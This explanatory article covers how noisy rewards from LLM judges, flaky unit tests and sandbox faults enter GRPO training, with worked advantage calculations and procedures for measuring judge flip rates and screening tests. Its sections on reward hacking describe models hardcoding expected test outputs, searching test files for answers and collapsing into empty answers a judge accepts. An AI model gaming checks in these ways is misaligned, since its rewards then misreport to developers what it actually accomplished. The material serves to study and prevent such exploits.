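# Random errors in rewards from LLM judges, flaky tests and unreliable sandboxes, and how they can start reward hacking in some training runs but not others

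## How a training reward is produced and where chance enters it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. A grader turns each attempt into a number (the reward), and an update makes attempts that scored well more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader is often an ordinary program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against unit tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Where no program can do the grading, as in open-ended writing, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

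*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of grader mistakes and concluded that the harm depends less on how often mistakes happen than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. Some mistakes recur every time, but others are intermittent. For example, a judge may reverse its verdict on a second reading, a test may pass on one run and fail on the next, or a server may crash halfway through. Intermittent mistakes may average out over many thousands of attempts, but that depends on how a single reward enters the update.

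### One coding task, from prompt to update

Suppose the task asks for a function that reads a set of files in parallel and counts the words in them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used algorithm for training on such tasks. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task, so it needs no second network to predict how well an attempt should do.

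The trainer draws a batch of tasks from its dataset, and the current model attempts each task several times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that write software tests, used eight.

In a coding rollout, the model often writes a file, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment for executing code), reads the output and edits the file again. *SkillForge* (2026), a paper on training agents over many steps, describes an update that trains the model only on the tokens it wrote, with the environment's output as context. The update therefore doesn't train the model to produce a spurious error message from the sandbox, but it does act on whatever the model wrote in response to that message.

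When the model stops, the grader runs the tests on the finished code. If they all pass the reward is 1, otherwise 0. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If two of the eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The variance here is divided by eight, as in *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training several agents together. Code that divides by seven gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so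 its advantages for the same group are +0.75 and −0.25.

The update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability and averages over the group (Rad, Filom and colleagues, *Rate or Fate?*, 2026). A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the rollout passes, the update reinforces its good idea, its clumsy variable names and any cheating it contains, whether or not they helped earn the reward. If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to that step, apart from any separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

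### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong attempt that the grader rewards, and a false negative is a correct attempt that it does not reward. Rad and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the probability that a wrong attempt receives a reward, and the false-negative rate as the probability that a correct attempt receives none.

On hard tasks, the share of rewards that are undeserved can be much higher than the false-positive rate. If the model gets 50 of 1,000 rollouts right and the false-positive rate is 1%, nine or ten of the 950 wrong rollouts are rewarded. If the grader also rewards all 50 correct rollouts, roughly one reward in six is undeserved.

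One error also changes the advantages of the whole group. If one of the six failures in the group above gets a false positive, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The misgraded rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while the two real successes drop from +1.73 to +1.29 and the other five failures from −0.58 to −0.77. If instead one of the two real successes gets a false negative, its advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and the other's rises because it is now the only rollout graded as a success.

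Both terms apply only once the developer has decided what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive if the developer wanted valid reasoning, but not an error if only the answer mattered. The word-counting task has the same ambiguity, because a function that reads the files one after another may pass every test while ignoring the request for parallel reading.

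### Where chance enters

If this task goes through the loop twice, the two updates will probably differ. Some causes of the difference would remain even if every grade were perfect.

| Source of chance | What it changes | Does a fixed seed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training tasks | What the model practises, and when | Yes |
| Token sampling | What the model writes | Yes, if the arithmetic also repeats exactly |
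| Floating-point rounding | Token probabilities and updates, very slightly | No |
| Sandbox fault during the rollout | What the model reads and does next | No |
| Sandbox fault during grading | The reward | No |
| Flaky test (same code, different results) | The reward | Only if the seed controls the cause |
| LLM judge | The reward | Not reliably, if an outside company runs it |

The seed is the number that initialises a run's random choices, such as the order of the tasks and the sampling of each token. Eight rollouts are a small sample of what the model might have written, so the group mean is a rough estimate. Rad and colleagues liken this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that affects small populations most. Random fluctuations in the group mean shrink with the square root of the group size and are separate from errors in the reward.

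Hardware arithmetic also adds variation. Computers round floating-point sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites evidence that this effect, together with parallel execution on graphics processors, can make runs differ even when code, settings and seeds stay the same.

Such rounding differences can have large effects. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles. An exact checker graded the answers, so there was no reward noise. They measured how often the model admitted failure after a wrong answer, which did not affect its reward. They kept the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the software split each batch into smaller pieces, which alters the rounding but not the mathematical objective. Across six such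 configurations, the admission rate ranged from 0.19 to 0.85, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.33 and 0.46. Repeating one configuration exactly gave bit-for-bit identical results in all five attempts.

Feng and colleagues also restored a saved training state at step 150 and changed only the later sampling. Ten continuations ended at step 300 with admission rates from 0.11 to 0.88. This was the widest range in eight such tests, but the median standard deviation within a test was 0.10.

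The same sources of chance can have almost no effect on performance on the rewarded task. *LODESTAR* (2026), a paper on question answering, reports two training runs on identical data files. The runs differed in rounding, sampling and the placement of the scoring processes, and their scores differed by 0.0010. Across data seeds, the standard deviation of the score was 0.0054. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that runs drift most in behaviour that training leaves weakly constrained. An exploit that is rewarded only occasionally might be one such behaviour, though they did not study exploits.

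The seed does not control most of the randomness in the grader and the sandbox. A sandbox may time out because another job has slowed the machine. A judge behind a commercial interface can vary for reasons that its customer never sees. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending a provider one byte-identical request 50 times with a fixed seed. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 replies were fully correct. The request was for a program rather than a verdict, but a judge on the same kind of service could vary in the same way.

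Whether a sandbox fault makes the reward wrong also depends on when it happens. A tool timeout in the middle of a rollout changes what the model does next, so the final code may be worse, and a reward of 0 is then accurate. A timeout while the tests are running can make the reward wrong because it doesn't change the code being tested.

### Three kinds of grading error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) divides grading errors into random and systematic ones. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct, so the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors depend on the task and the output, so their rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

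Engineers usually look for random errors by grading the same output again and seeing whether the error disappears. This check and Egashira and colleagues' definition can classify the same error differently, which matters for flaky tests and unreliable sandboxes. Three versions of the word-counting task show where they differ.

In one rollout the code is correct, but the server that runs the tests crashes and the reward is 0. This error is random in both senses, because grading again would fix it and the crash would have happened whatever code the model had written.

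In another rollout, the model writes code in which several threads add to a shared total without a lock, so one thread can overwrite another's addition (a race condition). Usually the total is wrong and the test fails, but in, say, one run in five the timing happens to work and the test passes. Grading again will probably expose this false positive, as it would the error caused by the crash. Unlike the crash, though, the one-in-five chance comes from the model's code, and handling the threads correctly would remove it. This is a behaviour-dependent error, a random error whose probability depends on what the model did.

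In the remaining case, the grading error is systematic, not random. The test checks a word-counting function on one fixed set of files containing 4,812 words, and the model's function returns 4812 without opening any of them. It passes every time, so repeating the test would not reveal the error. Established test suites have similar gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software repair problems. For 28.5% of those tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests even though it was already known to be wrong.

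Training changes what the model does, so it can raise the rate only of errors that depend on the model's behavior. Suppose 5% of rollouts contain the race condition and one in five of those passes, so that 1% of all rollouts get an undeserved reward. If training raises the share of rollouts with the race condition to 50%, then 10% of all rollouts get an undeserved reward, even though such code still passes only one time in five. A server that crashes on 1% of gradings, regardless of what the model writes, will still crash on 1% of them at the end of training.

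Egashira and colleagues saw a systematic error grow in this way. Their grader accepted sums that were close to the right answer but wrong, and the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Errors can also shrink in this way. When the grader rejected every answer in English, the false-negative rate started near 1 and fell quickly, with one of the models learning to answer in Chinese.

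A behaviour-dependent error may not grow. Roughly, the race condition spreads if its average reward is higher than its group's average. If it passes one time in five, its average reward is higher than that of a group in which everything else fails, but lower than that of a group in which most rollouts succeed honestly. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model can rarely solve. There is little direct evidence on this. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have audited the graders used for multi-step agent tasks but have not yet studied the graders' errors in training.

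### Reward hacking, and the question about identical runs

An exploit is a way of getting reward without doing the intended task, such as writing a function that just returns 4812 because the test expects that value. Reward hacking is a trained tendency to use exploits, as when a model has learned to search the test files for expected values on task after task.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, explains that reward hacking arises because passing unit tests is a proxy for working code, and training strengthens whatever scores well on the proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it more formally as optimisation shifting probability towards outputs that maximise the measured reward while degrading the true one. Their definition requires real harm to the intended objective, although training can produce a tendency to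 use exploits without such harm. On either definition, a single undeserved reward is not yet reward hacking, because the term describes a shift in what the model tends to do.

Suppose two runs have the same starting model, tasks and settings. In one, the code with the missing lock passes early by chance. It gets a positive advantage and becomes slightly more common, so it has more chances to pass again. In the other, the same code fails the first few times it is tested and becomes rarer before it ever receives a reward. Can an occasional false positive on an exploit make one run learn it while an otherwise identical run does not?

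Training runs that use the same recipe can turn out differently. Gupta and Joshi report ten runs with different seeds in which an LLM judge gave pass-or-fail rewards on mathematics problems. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and this behavior set in within about 170 steps. But changing the seed also changes the sampling and often the order of tasks, and the runs of Feng and colleagues diverged without any grading errors. A difference between two runs is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a lucky reward caused it.

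## Measuring how much a judge model's scores vary

An LLM judge may score the same answer 8 on one call and 9 on the next, even with the same prompt. A developer can measure this variation before training by having the judge score saved answers repeatedly. The effect of a given amount of variation on training is harder to work out, because GRPO can turn a very small difference in score into a large update.

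### Why the same answer gets different scores

A judge model usually writes a short explanation and then its verdict, one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how the software picks among them. At temperature 1, the software picks at random according to those probabilities, so the judge might start by calling an essay "concise" in one run and "thin" in another. The rest of the explanation and the score may follow from that word. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

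Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the variation, but on most servers it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the remaining variation to how servers group requests. The grouping can change the order in which numbers are added, and floating-point rounding depends on that order. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The same batch of requests gives exactly the same output every time, so the variation doesn't come from a graphics processor's parallel cores finishing at unpredictable times, as many engineers assume. That timing can change the order of addition in some operations, but generating text doesn't normally involve those operations.

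The batch size changes with how busy the server is, because the server processes requests from many users together. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one gets the higher probability, and everything written after that token can differ.

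Thinking Machines asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the processor routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

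The same conditions can arise in training, where a judge may receive hundreds of rollouts at once on a server shared with other jobs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also change a model's output. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought. The scores of a judge that reasons at length before its verdict may therefore vary more at temperature 0 than those of a judge that answers briefly.

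Developers who host their own judge can use the order-preserving routines, which raised the time for 1,000 short requests from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model. Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. If two answers are too close for the judge to separate reliably, deterministic arithmetic makes it return the same arbitrary verdict every time, so developers can no longer detect the problem by grading the answer again.

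### A procedure for repeated scoring

1. Save a sample of rollouts from the training run, including some complete groups of answers to the same task.
2. Send each answer to the judge ten times, with the prompt, temperature, model version and server that training uses. Turn off any cache that would return a stored reply.
3. Count unreadable replies separately from changed verdicts.
4. Compute a flip rate for pass-or-fail verdicts, or a standard deviation for numerical scores, for each answer before averaging over answers.
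5. Report close calls separately, and compare a subset of the verdicts with human labels.

A small sample can be informative. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found clear variation in two pilot studies of 50 and 80 prompts, which together cost about $33. In the larger pilot, about 24% of one judge's replies were unreadable because they hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. If a training program converts these replies to rewards of 0, they become false negatives that a flip rate computed only from readable verdicts would miss. Forcing the judge to fill in a fixed form almost eliminated the unreadable replies.

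Papers define the flip rate in more than one way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it as the share of gradings that differ from the most common verdict. Ayyagari defines it as the share of pairs of gradings that differ from each other. If a judge passes an answer on seven of ten gradings, the flip rate is 30% by Yagubyan's definition and 47% by Ayyagari's, because 21 (7 × 3) of the 45 possible pairs disagree. If only one of the ten gradings differs from the rest, the rates are 10% and 20%.

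An average flip rate also doesn't show how the flips are spread across items. Ayyagari therefore reports the share of items on which the judge changed its verdict at least once, and the flip rate on those items alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 12.5% of the items in one benchmark, and its flip rate on those items was 39.6%, which gives the overall rate of about 5%. The share of items with a changed verdict rises with the number of gradings, so it is comparable only between studies that grade each item the same number of times. If each grading has a 10% chance of differing from the usual verdict, five gradings will all agree 59% of the time, and ten will all agree 35% of the time.

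For numerical scores, the per-answer standard deviation is useful mainly when compared with the differences between answers. A deviation of half a point hardly matters when one essay deserves a 3 and another a 9, but it matters a great deal when eight essays all deserve close to 8, as they often will when the same model wrote them.

### How much judges vary in practice

Yagubyan chose two answers of similar quality for each of 29 tasks and asked two OpenAI models which answer was better. At temperature 1, with 50 repeats per pair, the mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, with ten repeats, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The averages are imprecise because there were only 29 tasks, with 95% confidence intervals from about 8% to 20% at temperature 1.

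Most pairs flipped much less often than the average. The median flip rate at temperature 1 was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Fourteen tasks averaged 2.9%, and the other fifteen averaged 23.6%. Yagubyan sorted the tasks into these groups by flip rate, which guarantees some gap between them, so a developer would do better to define close calls by an independent measure, such as human ratings.

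Some of these flips may not be random. Yagubyan varied which answer came first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would change its verdict whenever the order changed. At temperature 0, one task had a flip rate of 50%, the rate this judge would have if each order were used five times. The lower flip rates at temperature 0 than at temperature 1 are good evidence that sampling matters, but the remaining 2.8% and 7.9% may include flips caused by answer order as well as by batching.

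Ayyagari kept the order fixed, which rules out that explanation. Four judges on Google's cloud platform, run at temperature 0, each graded the same stored answers from ten models ten times. On Arena-Hard (500 user prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari counted how often two models' scores on the same question changed order between gradings.

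| Judge | Arena-Hard flips | AlpacaEval 2 flips | MT-Bench order changes | Mean MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |

The Arena-Hard rates differ about fortyfold between the most and least consistent judges. Nearly all of that difference comes from how often a judge gave the same item different grades. On those items, 34% to 40% of pairs of gradings disagreed for every judge. The experiment did not isolate the cause, but the batching effect is a plausible one.

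Which judge is steadier also depends on the format. Sonnet 4.6 was steadier than Sonnet 4.5 when comparing two answers but less steady when scoring them one at a time. GRPO usually needs a score for each answer, so the MT-Bench figures are more relevant to training. A developer should measure the judge in the format used to produce the reward.

Other studies report much less variation. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a judge rated how sycophantic 30 responses were, five times each, on a scale from −10 to +10. The standard deviation of each response's scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended ranking stayed near 0.88 at every temperature. But the responses came from three levels of sycophancy that the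 researchers had deliberately made distinct, with average scores of about −9, 6 and 9.5 in the wider dataset, so an error of one point would rarely reverse the order of two responses from different levels.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran two judges ten times over 650 questions. The average share of answer pairs on which a judge contradicted itself when the order was reversed barely changed between runs. Each question had six answers and so 15 pairs, and an average over 9,750 pairs can stay almost constant while individual verdicts change from run to run. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) likewise found that raising one judge's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 changed its average agreement with a reference program by at most 0.6 percentage points. That average covers thousands of records, so errors in opposite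 directions can cancel.

These results are compatible with the large flip rates because variation is small when the answers differ clearly or when the measure averages over many verdicts. Often neither is true in GRPO, which compares a handful of answers from one model and updates on each score. Among these experiments, the closest match to GRPO is the harder half of the benchmark by Feng, Wang and colleagues, in which one model wrote all six answers to each question. Even the best judges failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. This figure reflects both chance and position bias, so it is only a rough guide to how often a judge would change its score for a single answer.

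### Checking a stable judge against human labels

Repeated scoring measures only how consistent a judge is. Verma and colleagues tested six judges on 3,808 tasks in which a model had to call software tools in the right order. A program scored the same calls against a known solution. On hard tasks where the judges did not see that solution, all six agreed with the program at similar rates, between 77% and 82% for most of the models tested. Combining the six judges did no better than using the best one. The judges' mistakes overlapped, and scoring the same calls repeatedly would not have revealed those mistakes.

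The reference can also be wrong. A human annotator checked 120 of the records and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores overall, but with only 82.5% of its scores for the structure of the tool calls, because the program penalised harmless extra arguments. Human raters can also be inconsistent. In the reversal test by Feng, Wang and colleagues, they contradicted themselves on about a third of the harder pairs. At least two people should therefore label each answer in the comparison sample, and the developer should read the answers they disagree on before counting those against the judge.

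### How standardisation enlarges small differences

GRPO converts scores into advantages by standardising them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, which is useful when tasks differ in how widely their scores spread. However, the resulting advantages no longer show when a difference in scores was too small to mean anything.

Suppose eight answers all deserve an 8, but the judge happens to give one of them a 9. The mean is 8.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the 9 gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the judge gives 8.01 instead of 9, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation all shrink a hundredfold, so the advantages stay the same.

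| Scores for eight equally good answers | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One 9, seven 8s | 0.33 | +2.65 once, −0.38 seven times |
| One 8.01, seven 8s | 0.0033 | +2.65 once, −0.38 seven times |
| 7.8, 7.9, four 8s, 8.1, 8.2 | 0.11 | −1.79, −0.89, four zeros, +0.89, +1.79 |
| 6, 7, four 8s, 9, 10 | 1.12 | −1.79, −0.89, four zeros, +0.89, +1.79 |

These figures ignore the small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator, which matters only when the standard deviation is nearly as small as $\epsilon$ itself. Without it, the squared advantages of any group whose scores are not all equal add up to the size of the group:

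$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i^2 = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}{s^2} = \frac{8s^2}{s^2} = 8$$

A group whose scores differ only because of judge noise therefore gets advantages as large, on average, as a group with real differences in quality. The answer with the accidental 9 above gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct solution among eight attempts at a programming task. If the judge graded the eight answers again, it might give the 9 to a different answer, whose advantage would then rise from −0.38 to +2.65.

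Most groups contain both noise and real differences. If the two are independent, noise makes up roughly this share of the variance in the scores:

$$\text{noise share} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2+\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2}$$

Yagubyan measured a noise standard deviation of about 0.60 points on a 10-point scale, which gives a variance of 0.36. If the quality of the answers in a group has a standard deviation of 2 points, noise accounts for 0.36 / 4.36, or 8%, of the variance in their scores. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, noise accounts for 0.36 / 0.45, or 80%. If training makes the model's answers more alike, a judge that was adequate early on can later produce score differences that are mostly noise.

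Pass-or-fail verdicts have a similar problem. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of good answers at random. In a group of eight good answers, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Without the error, these groups would produce no update. With one failure, the wrongly failed answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

### When the noise averages out

If all eight answers are equally good and the judge's errors have the same distribution for each, every answer is equally likely to get the high score. The eight expected advantages are then equal, and since they add up to zero, each must be zero. Individual updates are still large, but they have no consistent direction.

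Such updates partly cancel over a long run. 10,000 random pushes of size 1 add up to a net push of about 100, because the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. A consistent push of 0.05 per group adds up to 500 over 10,000 groups. The averaging applies to habits that recur across many answers, such as using bullet points, since the model rarely writes the same long answer twice.

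The argument can fail if one style of answer draws more variable scores than another and the errors are lopsided, because standardisation can give a small, frequent gain the same weight as a large, rare loss. If all the answers have the same average score, and each answer's errors are as likely to be a given amount too high as too low, the expected advantages are still zero, even when some answers' scores vary more than others'.

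Suppose a judge always gives seven plain essays an 8. An eighth essay makes sweeping claims, and the judge gives it a 9 on four readings out of five and a 4 on the fifth, when it penalizes the claims for lacking support. This essay also averages 8. When the other seven scores are equal, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65 if it is higher and −2.65 if it is lower, however large the gap. The sweeping essay's expected advantage is therefore 0.8 × 2.65 − 0.2 × 2.65 = +1.59, and training makes sweeping claims more common even though they score no higher on average. Without the division, the expected advantage would be 0.8 × 0.875 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.

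Noise can also make the expected advantage negative. An essay that scores 10 one time in five and 7.5 otherwise also averages 8, but its expected advantage is −1.59. Both examples are extreme because the other seven scores never vary. The effect would be weaker if those scores were noisy too, and it would disappear if all eight essays used the same style.

When answers are graded against a pass mark, even a symmetrical spread in scores can change how many pass. Suppose the pass mark is 9 and two styles of answer both average 7, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the plain style's standard deviation is 0.6, about 0.04% of its answers pass. If the other style's is 2, about 16% pass. These undeserved passes are behaviour-dependent errors, since the model can get more of them by using the more variable style. If the average score is above the pass mark, more variability lowers the pass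 rate instead.

A developer can look for this pattern in the repeated scores by sorting the saved answers by visible traits such as length, formatting or confident tone. The developer should compare styles within each task, because variation also depends on the task. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate was 39% on coding and below 5% on general knowledge. Such a difference between tasks doesn't favour any style, because all the answers in a GRPO group share one task. For each style, the developer should compute the average score, the standard deviation and the share of gradings above the group's mean. Two styles with the same average score can receive different average advantages if that share differs.

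## Finding flaky tests before they are used as rewards

Repeated grading works for test suites as well as for judges, and the developer usually knows which test verdict is right. Most coding tasks come with a reference solution, such as the fix that a project's programmers wrote, and with the code from before the fix. A sound suite always passes the reference solution and always fails the unfixed code, so any other result is an error.

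### Why the same code can pass and fail

Many flaky tests depend on timing. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) describes a test that sleeps for one second and then checks that a timer shows one second, within 10 milliseconds. It passed all 100 runs without extra load on the machine, but failed 6 of 100 when other programs were competing for the processor and memory. Another test sends two web requests through a recorder and immediately checks that the recorder has stored both. The recorder works in the background, so the check can come too early. This test failed 51 of 100 runs with the extra load and never failed without it.

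Other tests are flaky because they depend on random numbers or rounding. One of Leal and colleagues' examples runs an optimiser from random starting points and fails when the optimiser gets stuck, whatever the load on the machine. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues, 2026) studied Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers, and tentatively attributed 30 of its 62 flaky tests to floating-point arithmetic. In some of these, results from two runs differed by about 10⁻¹⁶, which was more than the test allowed.

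Tests in a suite also affect one another through shared files, databases and variables. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) attributed 59% of flaky tests to test order and 28% to infrastructure. Networking and randomness accounted for most of the rest, in about equal parts.

Each cause can produce errors in both directions, as the word-counting task illustrates.

| Cause | How correct code can fail | How wrong code can pass |
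|---|---|---|
| Timing | A busy server pushes a correct count past a tight time limit | Threads without a lock happen to run one after another |
| Test order | An earlier test deletes a file that this test needs | An earlier test leaves the right total in a cache, and the broken function returns it |
| Random seed | A random file name contains a character that the test's own set-up cannot handle | The random text contains no hyphenated words, which the function miscounts |
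| Network | The download of the sample files fails | The test skips its checks when the download fails, and the grader treats a skip as a pass |
| Shared state | Two jobs write to the same temporary file | A results file from an earlier run is still there, and the test reads it |

A suite usually gives a reward only if every test passes, so adding tests reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A single chance failure is enough to reject a correct solution. If twenty independent tests each fail correct code 1% of the time, the suite rejects a correct solution 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% of the time. Faulty code passes only if every test that could catch the fault misses it in the same run. If three independent tests each catch a race condition 80% of the time, the faulty code passes 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But tests aren't always independent, because a busy server can affect several at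 once. Correct code would then fail less than 18% of the time, and faulty code would pass more than 0.8% of the time.

### Screening a task with repeated runs

1. Start every run in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment), so that no files survive from the previous run.
2. Run the suite on the reference solution several times, with a different test order and different random seeds each time. Every run should pass.
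3. Run the suite on the unfixed code several times. Every run should fail, and it should fail on the tests that check the missing work.
4. Use the processor, memory and time limits that training will use, and a similar load on the server.
5. Record the result of each test as well as the result of the suite, so that a changed verdict points to the test responsible.

Varying the random seed when checking for flaky tests matters even if training will use a fixed seed. With one fixed seed, the reference solution may pass every time while an equally correct solution fails because it draws its random numbers in a different order.

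Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed repeatable tasks for *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* because their training method restarts rollouts from intermediate points. They ran each reference patch three times in separate sandboxes, with different seeds and shuffled test orders, and kept a task only if the results were identical. This removed 166 tasks (6.8%) from SWE-Gym and 9.4% of the candidates from SWE-rebench, two collections of tasks from real software projects. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on time-zone conversion, randomised hashing, or the order of items in a Python set, which can change between runs.

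Li and colleagues also removed some causes of flakiness. They froze the versions of all downloadable packages and recorded the replies to web requests to reuse in later runs. Tests that depend on the order in which the file system lists files still varied a little, and the team accepted this as noise in the reward.

Freezing packages can replace a random error with a systematic one. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a package store from the reference solution's dependencies. The reference solution passed on all 11 selected tasks. But six of 15 other patches that had passed with normal package access failed every time, because they needed package versions that the store lacked. Rerunning the reference solution can't reveal this kind of error.

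*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that makes tasks by removing a feature from an existing program and asking the model to restore it. The pipeline checks each task in six fresh containers under the training settings. The tests must fail in the two containers with the starting code and pass in the four with the reference solution. This is stricter than only requiring repeated runs to agree, because a test suite that wrongly rejected the reference solution every time would meet that requirement.

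When a test is flaky, the developer can discard the whole task, as Li and colleagues did, or only the test. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, excludes only the tests whose results differ across three runs. This keeps more tasks, but a flaky test may be the only one that catches a particular fault. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a nine-month study of Google's Chromium browser, in which ignoring every failure of a flaky test would have missed 76% of the real regression faults. Deleting a flaky test can therefore remove some false negatives but introduce a false positive every time code has a fault that only that test would catch. If the task is worth the effort, repairing the test is safer.

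### What a few reruns miss

If a test fails correct code with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the reference solution passes all $n$ reruns with probability $(1-p)^n$. A test that fails correct code 5% of the time therefore has a 0.95⁴ = 0.81 probability of going undetected in four reruns.

| Failure rate on correct code | Survives 4 reruns | Survives 100 reruns | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
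|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | almost never | 14 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 96% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 90% | 2,995 |

Four clean passes are weak evidence that a test suite is stable, because at 95% confidence they rule out only failure rates above 53%. The suite of twenty slightly flaky tests, which rejects 18% of correct solutions, would pass all four reruns 45% of the time. With three runs, as in the filter that Li and colleagues used, a suite with a 5% failure rate gives inconsistent results only 14% of the time, so the filter keeps about six such tasks for every one it discards.

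Some flaky tests fail so rarely that many reruns can miss them. Kim and colleagues ran Qiskit's tests 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 years of processor time. Of 27,026 distinct tests, 62 were flaky, with a median failure rate of 0.09%. If a test fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 4.9% in 50 reruns and 63% in 1,000. If it fails 0.01% of the time, the chance is below 10% even in 1,000 reruns.

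These figures may be optimistic. Kim and colleagues warn that failures can cluster, for example when one server is overloaded for an hour, and clustering produces longer stretches without a failure than the formula predicts. Spreading reruns over several servers and times of day is therefore better than running them all at once. The study also kept the test order fixed, so it could not find tests that fail only in a different order.

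False negatives from the rarest flaky tests do little harm to training, however. A suite with one test that fails at the median Qiskit rate would wrongly reject about one correct solution in 1,100. Short screening can often find the more damaging flaky tests, such as the 13 of the 62 Qiskit tests that failed more than 10% of the time. A sensible policy is to run every task's tests a few times, and to run them many more times if training will use the task often or if the tests involve threads, random numbers or the network.

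Repeating tests on the same machine can miss flaky ones, so more repeats can't replace screening in the training environment. Leal and colleagues took 137 Python tests that earlier researchers had found to be flaky and ran each up to 200 times on new hardware, with half the runs under heavy load. Only 62 tests both passed and failed, while 61 passed every time. Extra load made little difference overall, with 51 flaky tests found under load and 49 without it, although it exposed the two timing problems described above. Some tests may have stopped being flaky because they were each run alone, so leftovers from other tests could not affect them.

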